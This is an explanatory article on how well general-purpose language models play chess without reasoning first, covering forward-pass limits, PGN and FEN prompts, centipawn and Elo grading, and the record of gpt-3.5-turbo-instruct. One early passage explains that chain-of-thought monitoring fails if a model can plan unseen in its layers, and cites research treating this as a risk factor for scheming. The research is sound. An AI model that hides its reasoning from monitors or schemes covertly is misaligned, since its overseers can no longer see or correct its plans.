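# How well general-purpose language models play chess and other board games without reasoning first

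## What an immediate move is and how it is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which fragment of text is likely to come next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others build such models mainly for writing, conversation and programming. Chess players have put enormous numbers of games on the internet as plain text, and a program that continues text can also continue a game. How well it plays depends a good deal on whether it writes out analysis first. When a user asks for a move at once, most general-purpose models play chess badly and often propose illegal moves. One exception, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct of 2023, played at roughly the level of a good club player. People still dispute whether a model that plays this way looks ahead in any sense or only recognises positions and their usual replies.

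### One forward pass

Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a fixed number of layers. One run through the layers is a *forward pass*, which produces a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one (the most likely, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the text and starts the next pass.

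Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each layer, at each token, can use what the layer below computed for that token and the ones before it. Information therefore moves up through the layers and forward along the text. It can return to an earlier layer only if the model writes a token, which the first layer then reads on the next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that a series of dependent steps, if long enough, has to go through the written text, which then serves as working memory. This written reasoning is usually called *chain of thought*, and developers now train *reasoning models* to produce a lot of it before they answer.

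A model that has to move immediately can't write out its reasoning first, which limits how many steps of computation it can do in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines "opaque serial depth" as the longest sequence of elementary operations, each depending on the one before, that a network can carry out between one readable token and the next. For a transformer with $L$ layers that processes $T$ tokens of text and represents each as a list of $D$ numbers, this depth grows no faster than $L(\log T + \log D)$. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the paper gives an upper bound of $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$, or 11,662 steps at the model's maximum text length.

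These steps are operations such as additions and multiplications, not chess moves, and a forward pass does a vast number of them in parallel. The bound therefore leaves room for a network to examine several short variations at once, but it limits long calculations in which each step needs the result of the last. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a general class of planning problems that no shallow circuit can solve if widely believed conjectures hold, and they infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass. Their argument concerns how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so it does not establish how many moves ahead a particular model could see on a board of 64 squares.

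The limit matters for AI safety because developers can monitor a model's chain of thought for signs of an intent to deceive or sabotage, but this reveals the model's plans only if it cannot plan without writing. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks that a model cannot do without written reasoning from tasks where it merely tends to write some. In the second case, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of safety, since the model may have done the important reasoning in its layers. Korbak and colleagues also call for tests of how much models can do without writing, for instance in a single forward pass. Redwood Research's *measuring no cot math time horizon* treats unwritten reasoning ability as a key risk factor for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, and measures it with maths problems that the model must answer immediately. A follow-up, Redwood Research's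 *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, extends the approach to 43 benchmarks, and the paper behind it, *Think Fast* (2026), includes chess puzzles in its tests.

### What counts as "without reasoning"

An immediate move is one that a model gives with no reasoning tokens before it, visible or hidden. Redwood Research uses the phrase "in a single forward pass" for its maths problems, but this is slightly too strict for chess, because a move such as Nf3 (knight to the square f3) can take two or three tokens, and each needs its own pass. If the first token is N, the model has already chosen the piece and gets another pass through all its layers to choose the square. That is a small advantage, but the move still counts as immediate because the tokens are the answer itself and leave no room for analysis.

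A move still counts as immediate if the model justifies it afterward, because the model produces its tokens in order and later text can't change the move. Even one sentence of justification before the move disqualifies it, because the next pass can use an intermediate result such as "The bishop attacks the knight on c6".

Models do not always give the move first, even when the prompt tells them to. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave several models 1,500 positions and asked for a move followed by a rationale of at most three sentences. They ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking switched off, but in 201 answers it still began with free-text reasoning and was cut off at the limit of 1,024 tokens. All but one of these answers came from the 500 positions the researchers had made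 by placing pieces at random. They scored a cut-off answer without a legal move as a failure, which puts Claude's illegal-move rate on the random positions at 72.0%. Without the cut-off answers, the rate is 54.3%. Neither figure is exactly the rate for immediate moves, because the first includes answers that opened with analysis and the second leaves out positions that, the researchers warn, are not a random sample.

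Reasoning models add a further difficulty because they can reason out of sight. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, users of the company's programming interface cannot see the reasoning tokens, though each response includes a count of them. Users can turn the effort down, but the names of the settings don't reliably show whether a model reasoned. On GPT-5, "minimal" means "few or no reasoning tokens", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*. On Gemini 3 Flash, it means no thinking for *most* queries, according to a Japanese edition of the developer guide, Google's *Gemini が考えています*, and an awkward chess position may well be an exception. A "minimal" move is therefore immediate only if the token count for that answer is zero. If a study does not give the count, its "minimal" moves should be labelled "little reasoning". The "none" setting, which OpenAI offers on GPT-5.5, is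 less ambiguous. Some newer models have no such setting. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists "low" as the lowest level for Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the setting cannot guarantee an immediate move from either.

Some prompts make a chat model copy out the whole game before it adds a move. The copied text contains no analysis, and it cannot carry intermediate results forward, because a faithful copy is the same whatever the model has computed along the way. But copying gives the model more forward passes than it would have if it answered directly. The resulting move involves no written reasoning but is not strictly immediate, so it should be reported separately in any comparison.

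### PGN and FEN

Testers usually give the position as text, in one of two notations. Take the Ruy López, one of the oldest openings in chess, after White's third move. In PGN (Portable Game Notation), the standard text record of a whole game, it looks like this:

```
1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5
```

Each move is in SAN (standard algebraic notation): a capital letter for the piece, or none for a pawn, and the square it goes to. A complete PGN file also has a header with the players' names, their ratings and the result. FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation) describes a single position and leaves out the moves that led to it:

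```
r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 3 3
```

The first block describes the board row by row, starting from Black's side, with capitals for White's pieces, small letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. The other fields are, in order, the side to move (b for Black), the remaining castling rights, a dash because no *en passant* capture is possible, the number of moves by either player since the last capture or pawn move, and the move number.

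The model has to do different work with each notation. With PGN, it has to reconstruct the board from the moves, which is called *state tracking*. "Nc6" does not give the square the knight came from, so the model must have kept track that Black has knights on b8 and g8, of which only the first can reach c6. Whether White may still castle depends on whether the king or the rook has moved at any point in the game. FEN gives the piece positions and castling rights directly, but the model has to interpret the digits, which count empty squares. To find that the white bishop on b5 attacks the black knight on c6, it must count along the third and fourth blocks and then relate the two counts. FEN also doesn't indicate how strong the players are, which a list of moves tends to reveal.

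How the text reaches the model depends on the kind of model. A *base model* is one that developers have trained only to continue text. Most then get further training to follow instructions or hold a conversation. A *chat model* is the familiar result: it answers messages, and a list of moves arrives as something that a user has sent. A *completion model* simply carries on with raw text. That last term is about how a company serves the model and not about its training, for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is a completion model even though OpenAI had tuned it to follow instructions. It was the last completion model that OpenAI still offered when the programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, wrote about it. (The literature is not uniform here. Pleiss and colleagues use "base models" for any model that they ran with no reasoning or minimal reasoning, chat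 models included.)

Getting an immediate move from a completion model is simple. In *Playing chess with large language models*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2023) wrote a PGN header for a game between Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, added the moves so far, and took the next tokens as the model's move. In one game the opponent castled kingside, which PGN writes as O-O, and the model continued with "-O", turning the opponent's move into O-O-O, or queenside castling. The prompt had ended without a space because tokenizers attach a space to the front of the next word. A less careful tester might have recorded an illegal move, but Carlini added a space in this one case, which fixed the problem.

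### Grading single moves

*Centipawn loss* measures how much a move worsens the position in the judgement of a chess engine, in hundredths of a pawn. Pleiss and colleagues define it as

$$\text{loss} = \min(\max(0,\ \text{eval}_{\text{before}} - \text{eval}_{\text{after}}),\ 1000)$$

with both evaluations from the point of view of the player who moves. Their engine was Stockfish 17.1, which is far stronger than any human. As a rough guide, they treat a loss below 10 as equal to the engine's own choice, 10 to 50 as a minor inaccuracy, 50 to 100 as a noticeable mistake, and anything far above 100 as a blunder.

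One sample position is the Ruy López, where Stockfish recommends Nf6. GPT-4o chose a6, a standard reply that loses 13 centipawns, and GPT-5 on minimal reasoning chose Nd4, which loses 43. GPT-3.5 chose Qc8, which is illegal because Black's own bishop stands on c8. A *random player*, a program that picks uniformly among the legal moves, happened to pick Nf6. The measure is useful only as an average over hundreds of positions, because a player can find a good move in any one of them by luck.

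The average also has a weakness, which is that an illegal move has no evaluation and the tester must choose a penalty for it. Pleiss and colleagues use the maximum of 1,000 centipawns. GPT-3.5 averaged 808 over all their positions and proposed an illegal move in 74.7% of them, so penalties account for 747 of the 808. The remaining 61 comes from the quarter of answers that were legal, and works out at about 240 centipawns per legal move. A random player never incurs the penalty, so it can score better than a model whose legal moves are better than its own. To separate illegal moves from weak ones, Pleiss and colleagues also drop the illegal moves and divide the loss on the legal ones by the random player's loss on the same type of position, so that a result of 1 means no better than chance. This is fairer, though it probably makes the models look a little better than they are, since the positions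 in which a model finds a legal move may be the easier ones.

An *illegal-move rate* can be a share of moves or a share of games, and the two differ greatly. If a model breaks the rules in 1% of its moves, independently each time, the probability that it does so at least once in a game of 40 moves is $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or about 33%. Testers also differ in what they count. For example, Pleiss and colleagues include answers from which they could not extract a move.

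### Rating whole games

For playing strength the usual measure is the *Elo rating*, after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and the difference between two ratings predicts the average score per game:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{opponent}} - R_{\text{player}})/400}}$$

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. To estimate a rating difference from results, one solves the formula for that difference. If a player scores 75%, then $10^{(R_{\text{opponent}} - R_{\text{player}})/400}$ must be 1/3, so the player's lead is $400 \log_{10} 3$, or about 191 points. With 100 games and no draws, a 75% score is compatible with any lead from roughly 120 to 280 points at the 95% confidence level. A model that loses every game has no finite rating under the formula, only an upper limit.

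The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings. Adding 300 points to every player in a pool would leave all its predictions unchanged, so the overall level of the ratings is a convention of that pool. Ratings of 1,800 on the chess site Lichess, from the international federation FIDE and on a list of chess engines are therefore not directly comparable, and only players who compete in more than one pool can link the scales. Puzzle ratings are on another scale, which Lichess derives from how often people solve each puzzle. Many tests of language models use a weakened engine as the opponent, and any error in the engine's estimated rating carries over to the model's rating. The forum post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, for example, puts the two lowest Stockfish levels on Lichess at "around" 850 and 950.

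A model's rating also depends on whether the tester counts an illegal move as a lost game, asks the model again, or plays a random legal move in its place.

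## The chess of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct

Text models had played some chess before 2023. Around 2020, experimenters trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on 3.5 million games. In *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023), the computer scientist Mathieu Acher recalls that the model handled the usual openings and could still produce legal moves 30 moves into a game, but it soon blundered, and people and engines beat it easily. When he tried GPT-3, a general-purpose model, it proposed many illegal moves.

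OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on 18 September 2023 as a model for ordinary text, and nothing in the company's account of it suggested a connection to chess. A later OpenAI documentation page, *gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct*, lists its intelligence as "Low" and its capabilities as similar to those of GPT-3-era models.

### The first reports

On the day OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, Grant Slatton (2023) wrote on X that it could play chess at around 1,800 Elo. He had previously tried to build a chess bot on GPT-4, expecting it to reach about 1,000 Elo. Even with long instructions, board descriptions and chain of thought, GPT-4 lost badly to an engine set to a search depth of one.

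For the new model, Slatton wrote a prompt that looked like a grandmaster game record, and he typed in Stockfish's moves by hand. The model readily beat Stockfish at level 4, which he put at 1,700, and lost "respectably" to level 5, which he put at 2,000. It never attempted an illegal move. In one game it sacrificed material in the opening, let Stockfish promote a pawn to no effect, and gave checkmate with a king and a pawn. Slatton also noticed that when the model blundered against level 5, it could still predict the move Stockfish would play to punish the blunder. He guessed that adding a tiny amount of search would take the model past 2,000.

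Slatton didn't say how many games he ran, and two engine settings are too few to establish a rating. He took some confidence from an estimate by Boris Power, an OpenAI employee, who had put the Elo at "around 1800" without publishing anything. But Slatton thought that figure referred to GPT-4, while Acher later took it as support for his own estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so it is better not to count it as evidence for either model.

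### Carlini's game records

Carlini automated the procedure within days. His header described a drawn game between Kasparov and Carlsen, rated 2,900 and 2,800. For each new move, his program resent the whole record with the latest moves added. The model kept nothing between requests, so it had to work out the position from the first move each time. Carlini connected the program to an account on Lichess, where anyone could challenge it.

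Good replies to 1. e4 are weak evidence of skill, since that opening must appear many times in the model's training text. Carlini therefore put more weight on a few dozen games that had reached positions never seen online. The model still played remarkably well in them, and it never made an illegal move in at least a few thousand. Playing legally requires more than knowing how each piece moves, because a player may not leave their own king in check or castle through an attacked square, and may capture *en passant* only on the move right after the enemy pawn's double step.

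New positions of this kind can still be ordinary, because almost every ordinary game leaves the known records at some point while still resembling thousands of others. Two further trials by Carlini show how much the model relied on the game looking ordinary. In the first, he played the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king on move two. The sensible reply is to develop a piece. The model moved its own king, which is one of the worst replies but a common one among people playing the opening for fun.

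In the second trial, Carlini kept the positions the same but changed the moves leading to them. He used a program called proofgame, which can find a legal sequence of moves to a given position, however absurd the moves, to create false histories for a set of chess puzzles. The model did only about half as well with these histories as with the real game records. He offered two explanations. The absurd moves may have suggested that the players were weak, making weak moves the likely continuation, or they may have disrupted the model's tracking of the board. The trial does not show which explanation is right, but either way the model's strength depended on the text as well as the position.

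### Acher's 573 games

Acher objected that nearly all results reported until then came from a few games with one prompt against one engine. On a budget of $100, he collected 878 games by four OpenAI models. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played 573 of them, 401 as White and 172 as Black. It played 439 ordinary games against Stockfish, 73 against Stockfish after random opening moves, and 61 against a player that moved at random.

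He had the model play Stockfish 16, weakened to several skill levels with estimated ratings from 1,300 to 2,000. The standard prompt was a PGN header for an invented world championship game between Carlsen (2,885) and Ian Nepomniachtchi (2,812), which White had won. In 99 games he used an altered header, for a tournament in Rennes between two players who don't exist, "MVL, Magnus" (2,737) and "Ivanchuk, Ian" (2,612). He ran most games at *temperature* 0, where the software almost always picks the most likely token. He ran 23% of the ordinary Stockfish games at 0.8, where it sometimes picks less likely ones. He limited each answer to five or six tokens, enough for a move but not for analysis.

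The model scored 142 points in the 439 ordinary games against Stockfish, or 32%, with an illegal move counted as a loss. Acher converted this score into a rating using a FIDE method, which adjusts the opponents' average rating up or down depending on the score. The result was 1,696, or 1,743 without the 70 games in which the model gave an illegal move. At temperature 0 the two figures rose to 1,742 and 1,789, and Acher's final estimate was 1,750, give or take 50.

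The altered header made no visible difference to the model's strength, which was 1,752 with all games counted, against 1,742 with the original header, so famous names are evidently not essential. But both headers included the ratings of very strong grandmasters, so the comparison doesn't test whether the ratings matter.

The games against the random player tested the model in positions that no human game would contain, because random moves quickly lead to them. The model won 44 of the 45 games without an illegal move and drew the last by repetition. Acher also began 73 games with ten random moves before the model and Stockfish took over, and the model played an illegal move in only two of them. He concluded that a post on X, which has since disappeared, was wrong to suggest that GPT models fail when a game begins with random moves. These 73 games cannot be used to rate the model, because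 the random moves usually left one side with a clear advantage. The model's games against Stockfish averaged 50 moves and went up to 174, and it did not break down in the long ones.

The other three models did much worse. The table gives the number of games in which each model produced an illegal move, as Acher counted them:

| Model | How it was served | Against Stockfish | Against the random player |
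|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | completion | 70 of 439 (16%) | 16 of 61 (26%) |
| GPT-4 | chat | 30 of 94 (32%) | 26 of 85 (31%) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | chat | 28 of 30 (93%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| text-davinci-003 | completion | 51 of 52 (98%) | 21 of 21 (100%) |

GPT-4 was rated 1,305 when all its games against Stockfish were counted. Acher concluded that training for chat makes a model worse at chess, and called his results the first solid evidence for this. The evidence is weaker than he claimed, because he could not compare one model before and after chat training, and the models may have seen quite different amounts of chess. The last row of the table also shows that a completion model can fail almost every time. Explaining why one completion model succeeded and another failed requires looking at training data and prompts.

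### Why early users saw no illegal moves

An illegal move in 16% of games is hard to square with Slatton and Carlini, who saw none. Most of the difference comes from what Acher counted. He treated any answer that was not a playable move as illegal, and his list of the 70 offending answers breaks down like this:

- 53 were game results, either "1-0" (White wins) or the fragment "1-".
- 6 were pawn promotions without the new piece, such as "gxh8=" where "gxh8=Q" would have been legal.
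- 5 were the beginnings of comments, which PGN puts in curly brackets.
- 6 were moves that broke the rules of chess.

The model answered "1-0" 49 times, 48 of them when it was playing Black. Acher checked those 48 positions with Stockfish. In 19 of them, White had a forced mate, in 25 White had a very large advantage, and only 4 were unclear. The answer could be read as a resignation, but Acher preferred to read it as text completion that happened to be right about the position. Grandmasters seldom play on in hopeless positions, so in a real game record the result would often come next.

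Acher's header probably made the model more likely to answer "1-0", since it already listed a win for White, whereas Carlini's listed a draw. Acher did not test this, as his altered header also listed a win for White. With that header, 16 of the 19 illegal answers were again "1-0". A user who typed in moves by hand would probably have taken "1-0" for a resignation and recorded a normal loss.

The remaining six were real violations, spread over 23,066 moves in the ordinary Stockfish games, or about one in 3,800. Acher examined these and two more from the games with random openings. Of the eight, three moved a piece that was shielding the king from check, three jumped over a piece in the way, one captured a pawn of the model's own colour, and one moved a pawn to a square it could not reach. If Carlini saw 3,000 moves and the rate was the same, he had about a 46% chance of seeing no violations,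 so the fact that he saw none is compatible with Acher's data.

Another user, whose post Slatton shared, reported a similar result from a larger sample the same week. The model played 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and 99.7% of its 8,000 moves were reportedly legal. Acher's overall rate was also 99.7%, although 16% of his games contained an illegal answer.

Unlike gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's, almost all of GPT-4's illegal answers against Stockfish were moves that the position did not allow. GPT-4 also had an advantage, because Acher's program completed its promotions automatically but did not do so for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The gap between the two models in legal play is therefore much wider than the figures of 16% and 32% suggest.

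### How firm the rating is

The model's rating is 1,696 if games that ended in an illegal answer count as losses, and 1,743 if they are dropped. Dropping them inflates the rating, because the model was losing most of those games. Splitting the results by colour makes this clear. Without those games, the model seems much stronger with Black (1,809) than with White (1,725), which would be odd, since White has a small advantage in chess. With all games counted, its rating is 1,671 with Black and 1,715 with White.

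The full count, in turn, is slightly too harsh, because a model that writes "gxh8=" is about to get a new queen and may well be winning. Acher's figures imply that the average opponent was rated about 1,830. If the model had won all 11 games that ended with an unfinished promotion or a comment, its rating would have been about 1,720, so the treatment of forfeits matters less than it first appears, as long as the count includes the lost games.

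Temperature matters more. With all games counted, the rating fell from 1,742 at temperature 0 to 1,519 at 0.8. Illegal moves were also more common at the higher setting, occurring in about 29% of games compared with about 12% at temperature 0, based on the shares Acher gives. He thought the increase was only slight because 41 of the 70 games with illegal moves were at temperature 0 and 29 at 0.8, but he had played far fewer games at 0.8. The opponents and colours may have differed between the two groups, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though a loss of more than 200 rating points is unlikely to be chance. The 1,742 rating is a better estimate of what the model could do than the pooled 1,696, which mixes the two settings.

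With several hundred games, chance alone accounts for an error of only about 35 or 40 points either way. The ratings of the Stockfish levels are a larger source of doubt. Acher took them from estimates calibrated for one version of the engine, and he warned that settings and hardware can change its strength. Playing more games would not reveal an error in those estimates. Using FIDE's method also does not make 1,750 a FIDE rating, although Acher treats it as one when he places the model in the top 15% of blitz players on Lichess.

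*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) later used Carlini's PGN method to have the model play 181 blitz games on Lichess, nearly all against other bots. The model reached a rating of 1,755. This is close to Acher's 1,750, but partly by luck, since the two scales differ. Ratings also depend heavily on the pool of opponents. The team's own chess network was rated 2,299 against bots and 2,895 against humans. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost games that bots would play on, that the two groups' ratings drift apart because they rarely meet, and that bots may punish tactical mistakes more severely. If the same gap applied to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, its rating against people would be far higher, but no one seems to have published such a rating.

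The second measurement, from the leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* in November 2026, is lower. The model had 1,643 points after 118 games, with a 95% interval from 1,545 to 1,741. It was still the highest-rated model that does not reason before it moves. It rated just above Maia-1100 (1,628) and well below Maia-1900 (1,816), two networks that imitate human players of different strengths. The leaderboard gives models a second try after an illegal move, and 99.6% of this model's moves were legal on the first try. Some of its 39 draws came against a random player, in games where the same position occurred five times before the model could win.

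Together, the tests support a rating of roughly 1,650 to 1,750, on scales set by engines and bots, when the model sees a full game record and plays its most likely move. Slatton's figure of 1,800 is a little higher than the larger samples show. "A good club player" is a fair description by Lichess standards but perhaps a generous one over the board. The leaderboard converts a Lichess Classical rating of 1,740 to only about 1,468 on FIDE's scale and offers no conversion for ratings as low as the model's. That conversion relies on a survey of human players, and the DeepMind team's experience suggests that a program's rating among bots may understate its results against people. Converting to FIDE's scale would lower the model's rating and adjusting for human opponents would raise it, but the published games don't establish how large either correction should be.

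### The end of public access

OpenAI announced the model's retirement on 26 September 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave the shutdown date as 28 September 2026. By 18 November 2026, the model was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. The list covers only future dates, so the model's absence suggests, but doesn't confirm, that it was shut down on schedule. OpenAI defines a shutdown as the point when a model stops accepting requests through the standard API. Developers can get dedicated capacity after that "in some cases" through OpenAI's sales team.

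OpenAI never released the model's weights, so outsiders could use it only through OpenAI. Carlini's program and Acher's experiment code are public, but the model they call is no longer available. Records of the games survive, many of them on Lichess. Anyone can still replay the games, use a newer engine to calculate the centipawn loss of each move, or count the illegal answers under a different rule.

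Researchers without special access can no longer run new experiments on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. They can't change the result in Acher's header to a draw to see whether the "1-0" answers disappear, lower the players' ratings while leaving everything else the same, or enter the model in a pool of human opponents. To investigate why it played so well, they have to experiment on other models.

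## Why chess skill depends on training data and prompt format

In November 2024, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight had 13 language models play Stockfish at its lowest difficulty. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, whose chess skill was first reported in 2023, did well. Almost all of the models lost badly, including several much newer ones. Some readers were surprised that the others did so poorly. Rauno wrote in *Rauno's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread about the results, of having assumed since the 2023 reports that base models in general were decent at chess.

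### Thirteen models against the weakest Stockfish

dynomight tested models ranging from a small version of Meta's Llama to OpenAI's chat models, including both the base and chat versions of some open models. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) notes that every model got the same query, which contained the game so far and instructions to act as a chess grandmaster and give the next move in standard notation with no explanation.

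An illegal move did not lose the game. For the open models, dynomight listed the legal moves and applied a *grammar*, a filter that blocks any token that can't be part of a legal move. OpenAI's service did not support grammars, so its models had up to ten tries at each move before the program picked a legal one at random. If a quarter of a model's answers were illegal and its errors were independent, it would fail all ten tries only about once in a million moves, though errors probably cluster in difficult positions. The experiment therefore mostly compared the quality of legal moves, and most of the models chose terrible ones.

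The filter may have made the open models look slightly worse than they were, because it works one token at a time. If a model starts to write an illegal knight move, the N passes the filter as long as some knight can move legally. The model must then complete a legal knight move, even if it gave a bishop move a higher probability. This could cause a few bad moves per game, but it hardly explains why the open models lost so heavily to the weakest Stockfish.

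The blogger suggested four possible explanations:

- Large base models can play chess, but instruction tuning destroys the skill.
- gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct saw more chess games in training than the other models.
- Some transformer architectures suit chess better than others.
- Different kinds of training data compete, so a model that learns a lot about other things may learn less chess.

### OpenAI's chess data

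The best evidence on training data is in an appendix to OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper about whether weak models can supervise stronger ones. OpenAI disclosed there that it included chess games in PGN in the data for GPT-4's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text. It used only games whose players had an Elo of 1,800 or higher. These games record the moves people played, including their mistakes, rather than the best move in each position.

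The appendix doesn't give the number of games, their source or the pool in which the players earned their ratings. But the rating cutoff shows that OpenAI selected its chess data deliberately. A model that learns chess from ordinary web pages also learns from beginners' games, and because its task is to predict the next move, it learns to predict their blunders.

No comparable statement about GPT-3.5 seems to exist. One reader of dynomight's blog recalled hearing on a podcast that OpenAI had trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on millions of chess games, but could not say which podcast. The closest thing dynomight could find was the GPT-4 appendix, which the writer Gwern Branwen had pointed out. A reasonable guess is that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from a similar collection, because OpenAI released it six months after GPT-4 and it plays well. But this guess is partly based on the model's skill,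 so it isn't independent evidence of what caused that skill.

OpenAI placed both gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and text-davinci-003 in the GPT-3.5 series, but text-davinci-003 produced an illegal move in nearly every game Acher had it play. Whatever made gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct good at chess was evidently not shared by every model in the series.

The model's rating of roughly 1,650 to 1,750 has little to do with the 1,800 cutoff. The cutoff is the lowest rating in the GPT-4 collection, so the average player in it was stronger. A model that imitates these players could be weaker than they are because it loses track of the board, or stronger because always choosing the most common move avoids many individual mistakes.

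According to the appendix, OpenAI converted its chess puzzles to GPT-4's pretraining format. The two sample prompts have no header and repeat the move number before Black's move, as in "1. d4 1... Nf6". Most outside tests use the ordinary form, "1. d4 Nf6". GPT-4 surely trained on some games in the ordinary form from the web, but it may have trained on far more games in the repeated-number form. If so, outside tests may understate how well it can play. No one seems to have published a comparison of the two formats.

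The evidence that other developers' training data lacks chess is indirect, since it comes from their models' weak play. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), a public benchmark of 1,000 puzzles, gave each model a short text description of the board. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 50.1% of them and GPT-4 19.5%, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 7.2% and gave an illegal move in 46.4% of its answers. These are all chat models, so chat training alone can't explain the gap between the companies. A difference in chess data could explain both this gap and the open base models' poor results against Stockfish, but the companies differ in other ways too.

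### Architecture and competing data

A small model called ChessGPT makes architecture an unlikely explanation. Prince describes it as a transformer with just eight layers, far fewer than the large open models in dynomight's test. It learned from around 16 million games in PGN, read one character at a time, without being given the rules. It plays at around 1,300 Elo, well below gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but its play shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to play a real game of chess from game records alone, given enough of them.

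One of dynomight's readers objected to comparisons of this kind, on the grounds that many chess transformers receive a description of the board and pick from a fixed list of moves, which is closer to classifying medical images than to writing text. That is true of some of the networks that came up in the discussion, and dynomight conceded that those results were easy to misread. The objection doesn't apply to ChessGPT, which continues a game record just as a language model does.

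ChessGPT leaves open whether a model that also learns law, French and Python can learn chess equally well. The fourth explanation is that such a model may learn chess less well because it has a limited number of parameters, and training adjusts them to reduce errors over the whole collection of text. If only a tiny share of that text is chess, a circuit that tracks the board may not reduce the total error enough to justify the parameters it uses.

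To test this hypothesis properly, a researcher would have to train several models on the same games, each with a different amount of other text. A commenter on a later experiment suggested something similar, training a model from scratch on half chess and half web pages. Without such a test, the hypothesis is hard to distinguish from the simpler one that the other models saw too few games, since chess makes up a small share of the training data in both cases. Model size also matters. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which used base models from the GPT-4 family, the larger models solved more chess puzzles without extra training.

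### What instruction tuning does and does not destroy

The first explanation can't be right as worded, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is itself instruction-tuned. A narrower version could still be right, in which the damage comes from training for conversation or from the conversational format.

The open models also seem to count against the narrower version. In those families, dynomight found no gap between base and chat models nearly as large as the one between gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and OpenAI's chat models. If an open base model can't play chess, chat training has no skill to destroy. However, someone who replied to Rauno pointed out that dynomight had given the base models an instruction, and that a bare game record like Carlini's would have been a more natural test. The comparison favoured gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which got the same query but had been tuned to follow instructions. The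 open base models might do better with a bare record, but that wouldn't guarantee good play, since text-davinci-003 was also a completion model and failed even with a full PGN header.

GPT-4, the one model whose chess data OpenAI has described, is the clearest sign that chess data is not enough for strong play. In September 2023 the programmer Adam Karvonen had it play 30 games against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. GPT-4 was newer and generally far more capable, but it did much worse, and many of its losses came from illegal moves. In Acher's tests, GPT-4 also produced an illegal move in about a third of its games.

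A match that ends at the first illegal move measures reliability as much as strength, so Karvonen's result doesn't show how much better gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's legal moves were. It does show that a company can include strong players' games in pretraining and still release a model that regularly makes illegal moves. Either chat training had erased some of what GPT-4 learned from those games, or GPT-4 still had the knowledge and the usual prompts did not bring it out.

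### Three examples and a copy of the game

Early evidence suggested that prompts mattered a good deal. In 2023, people laughed at ChatGPT's absurd chess, but *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reported that it could play at around 1,000 Elo with the right prompt.

In a second post a week later, dynomight looked for prompts that would make OpenAI's newer chat models play better chess. Willison reports in a note about the post that after a lot of prompt engineering, GPT-4o became almost as good as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two most helpful changes were including just three examples, each with a list of moves and the expected reply, and having the model repeat the whole game before giving its move, which dynomight called "regurgitation".

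Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, also improved play, as long as dynomight left the three examples out of the prompt. None of these methods made a chat model play quite as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Listing the legal moves in the prompt made play worse. Such lists almost never appear in game records, so they may have made the prompt less like the text the model learned chess from.

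Copying out the game could help in two ways. The first concerns format. A chat model's developer uses software that wraps the user's text in markers showing who is speaking, and sometimes adds instructions that the user never sees. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion of dynomight's first post complained that this makes it impossible to give a chat model raw text and have it continue. But a chat model that has just written out 20 moves of a game is in almost the same situation as a completion model, because the text immediately before the next token is a game record and the most likely continuation is a move.

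The other possibility is that copying the game gives the model more computation. The model processes the moves a second time, now with the whole record and the question in context, and can use the new internal results when it chooses a move. Willison describes the technique as a way to help the model reconstruct the state of the board. The extra passes can't carry a calculation forward, but they may make the model's representation of the board more reliable.

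Format is probably a large part of the explanation. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays well without copying anything, and the three examples improved play even though they contained nothing about the current position. A cleaner test would have the model copy the game in plain English, as in "White's knight goes to f3", which would keep the extra passes but remove the familiar notation. If play got worse again, the notation must have caused most of the improvement.

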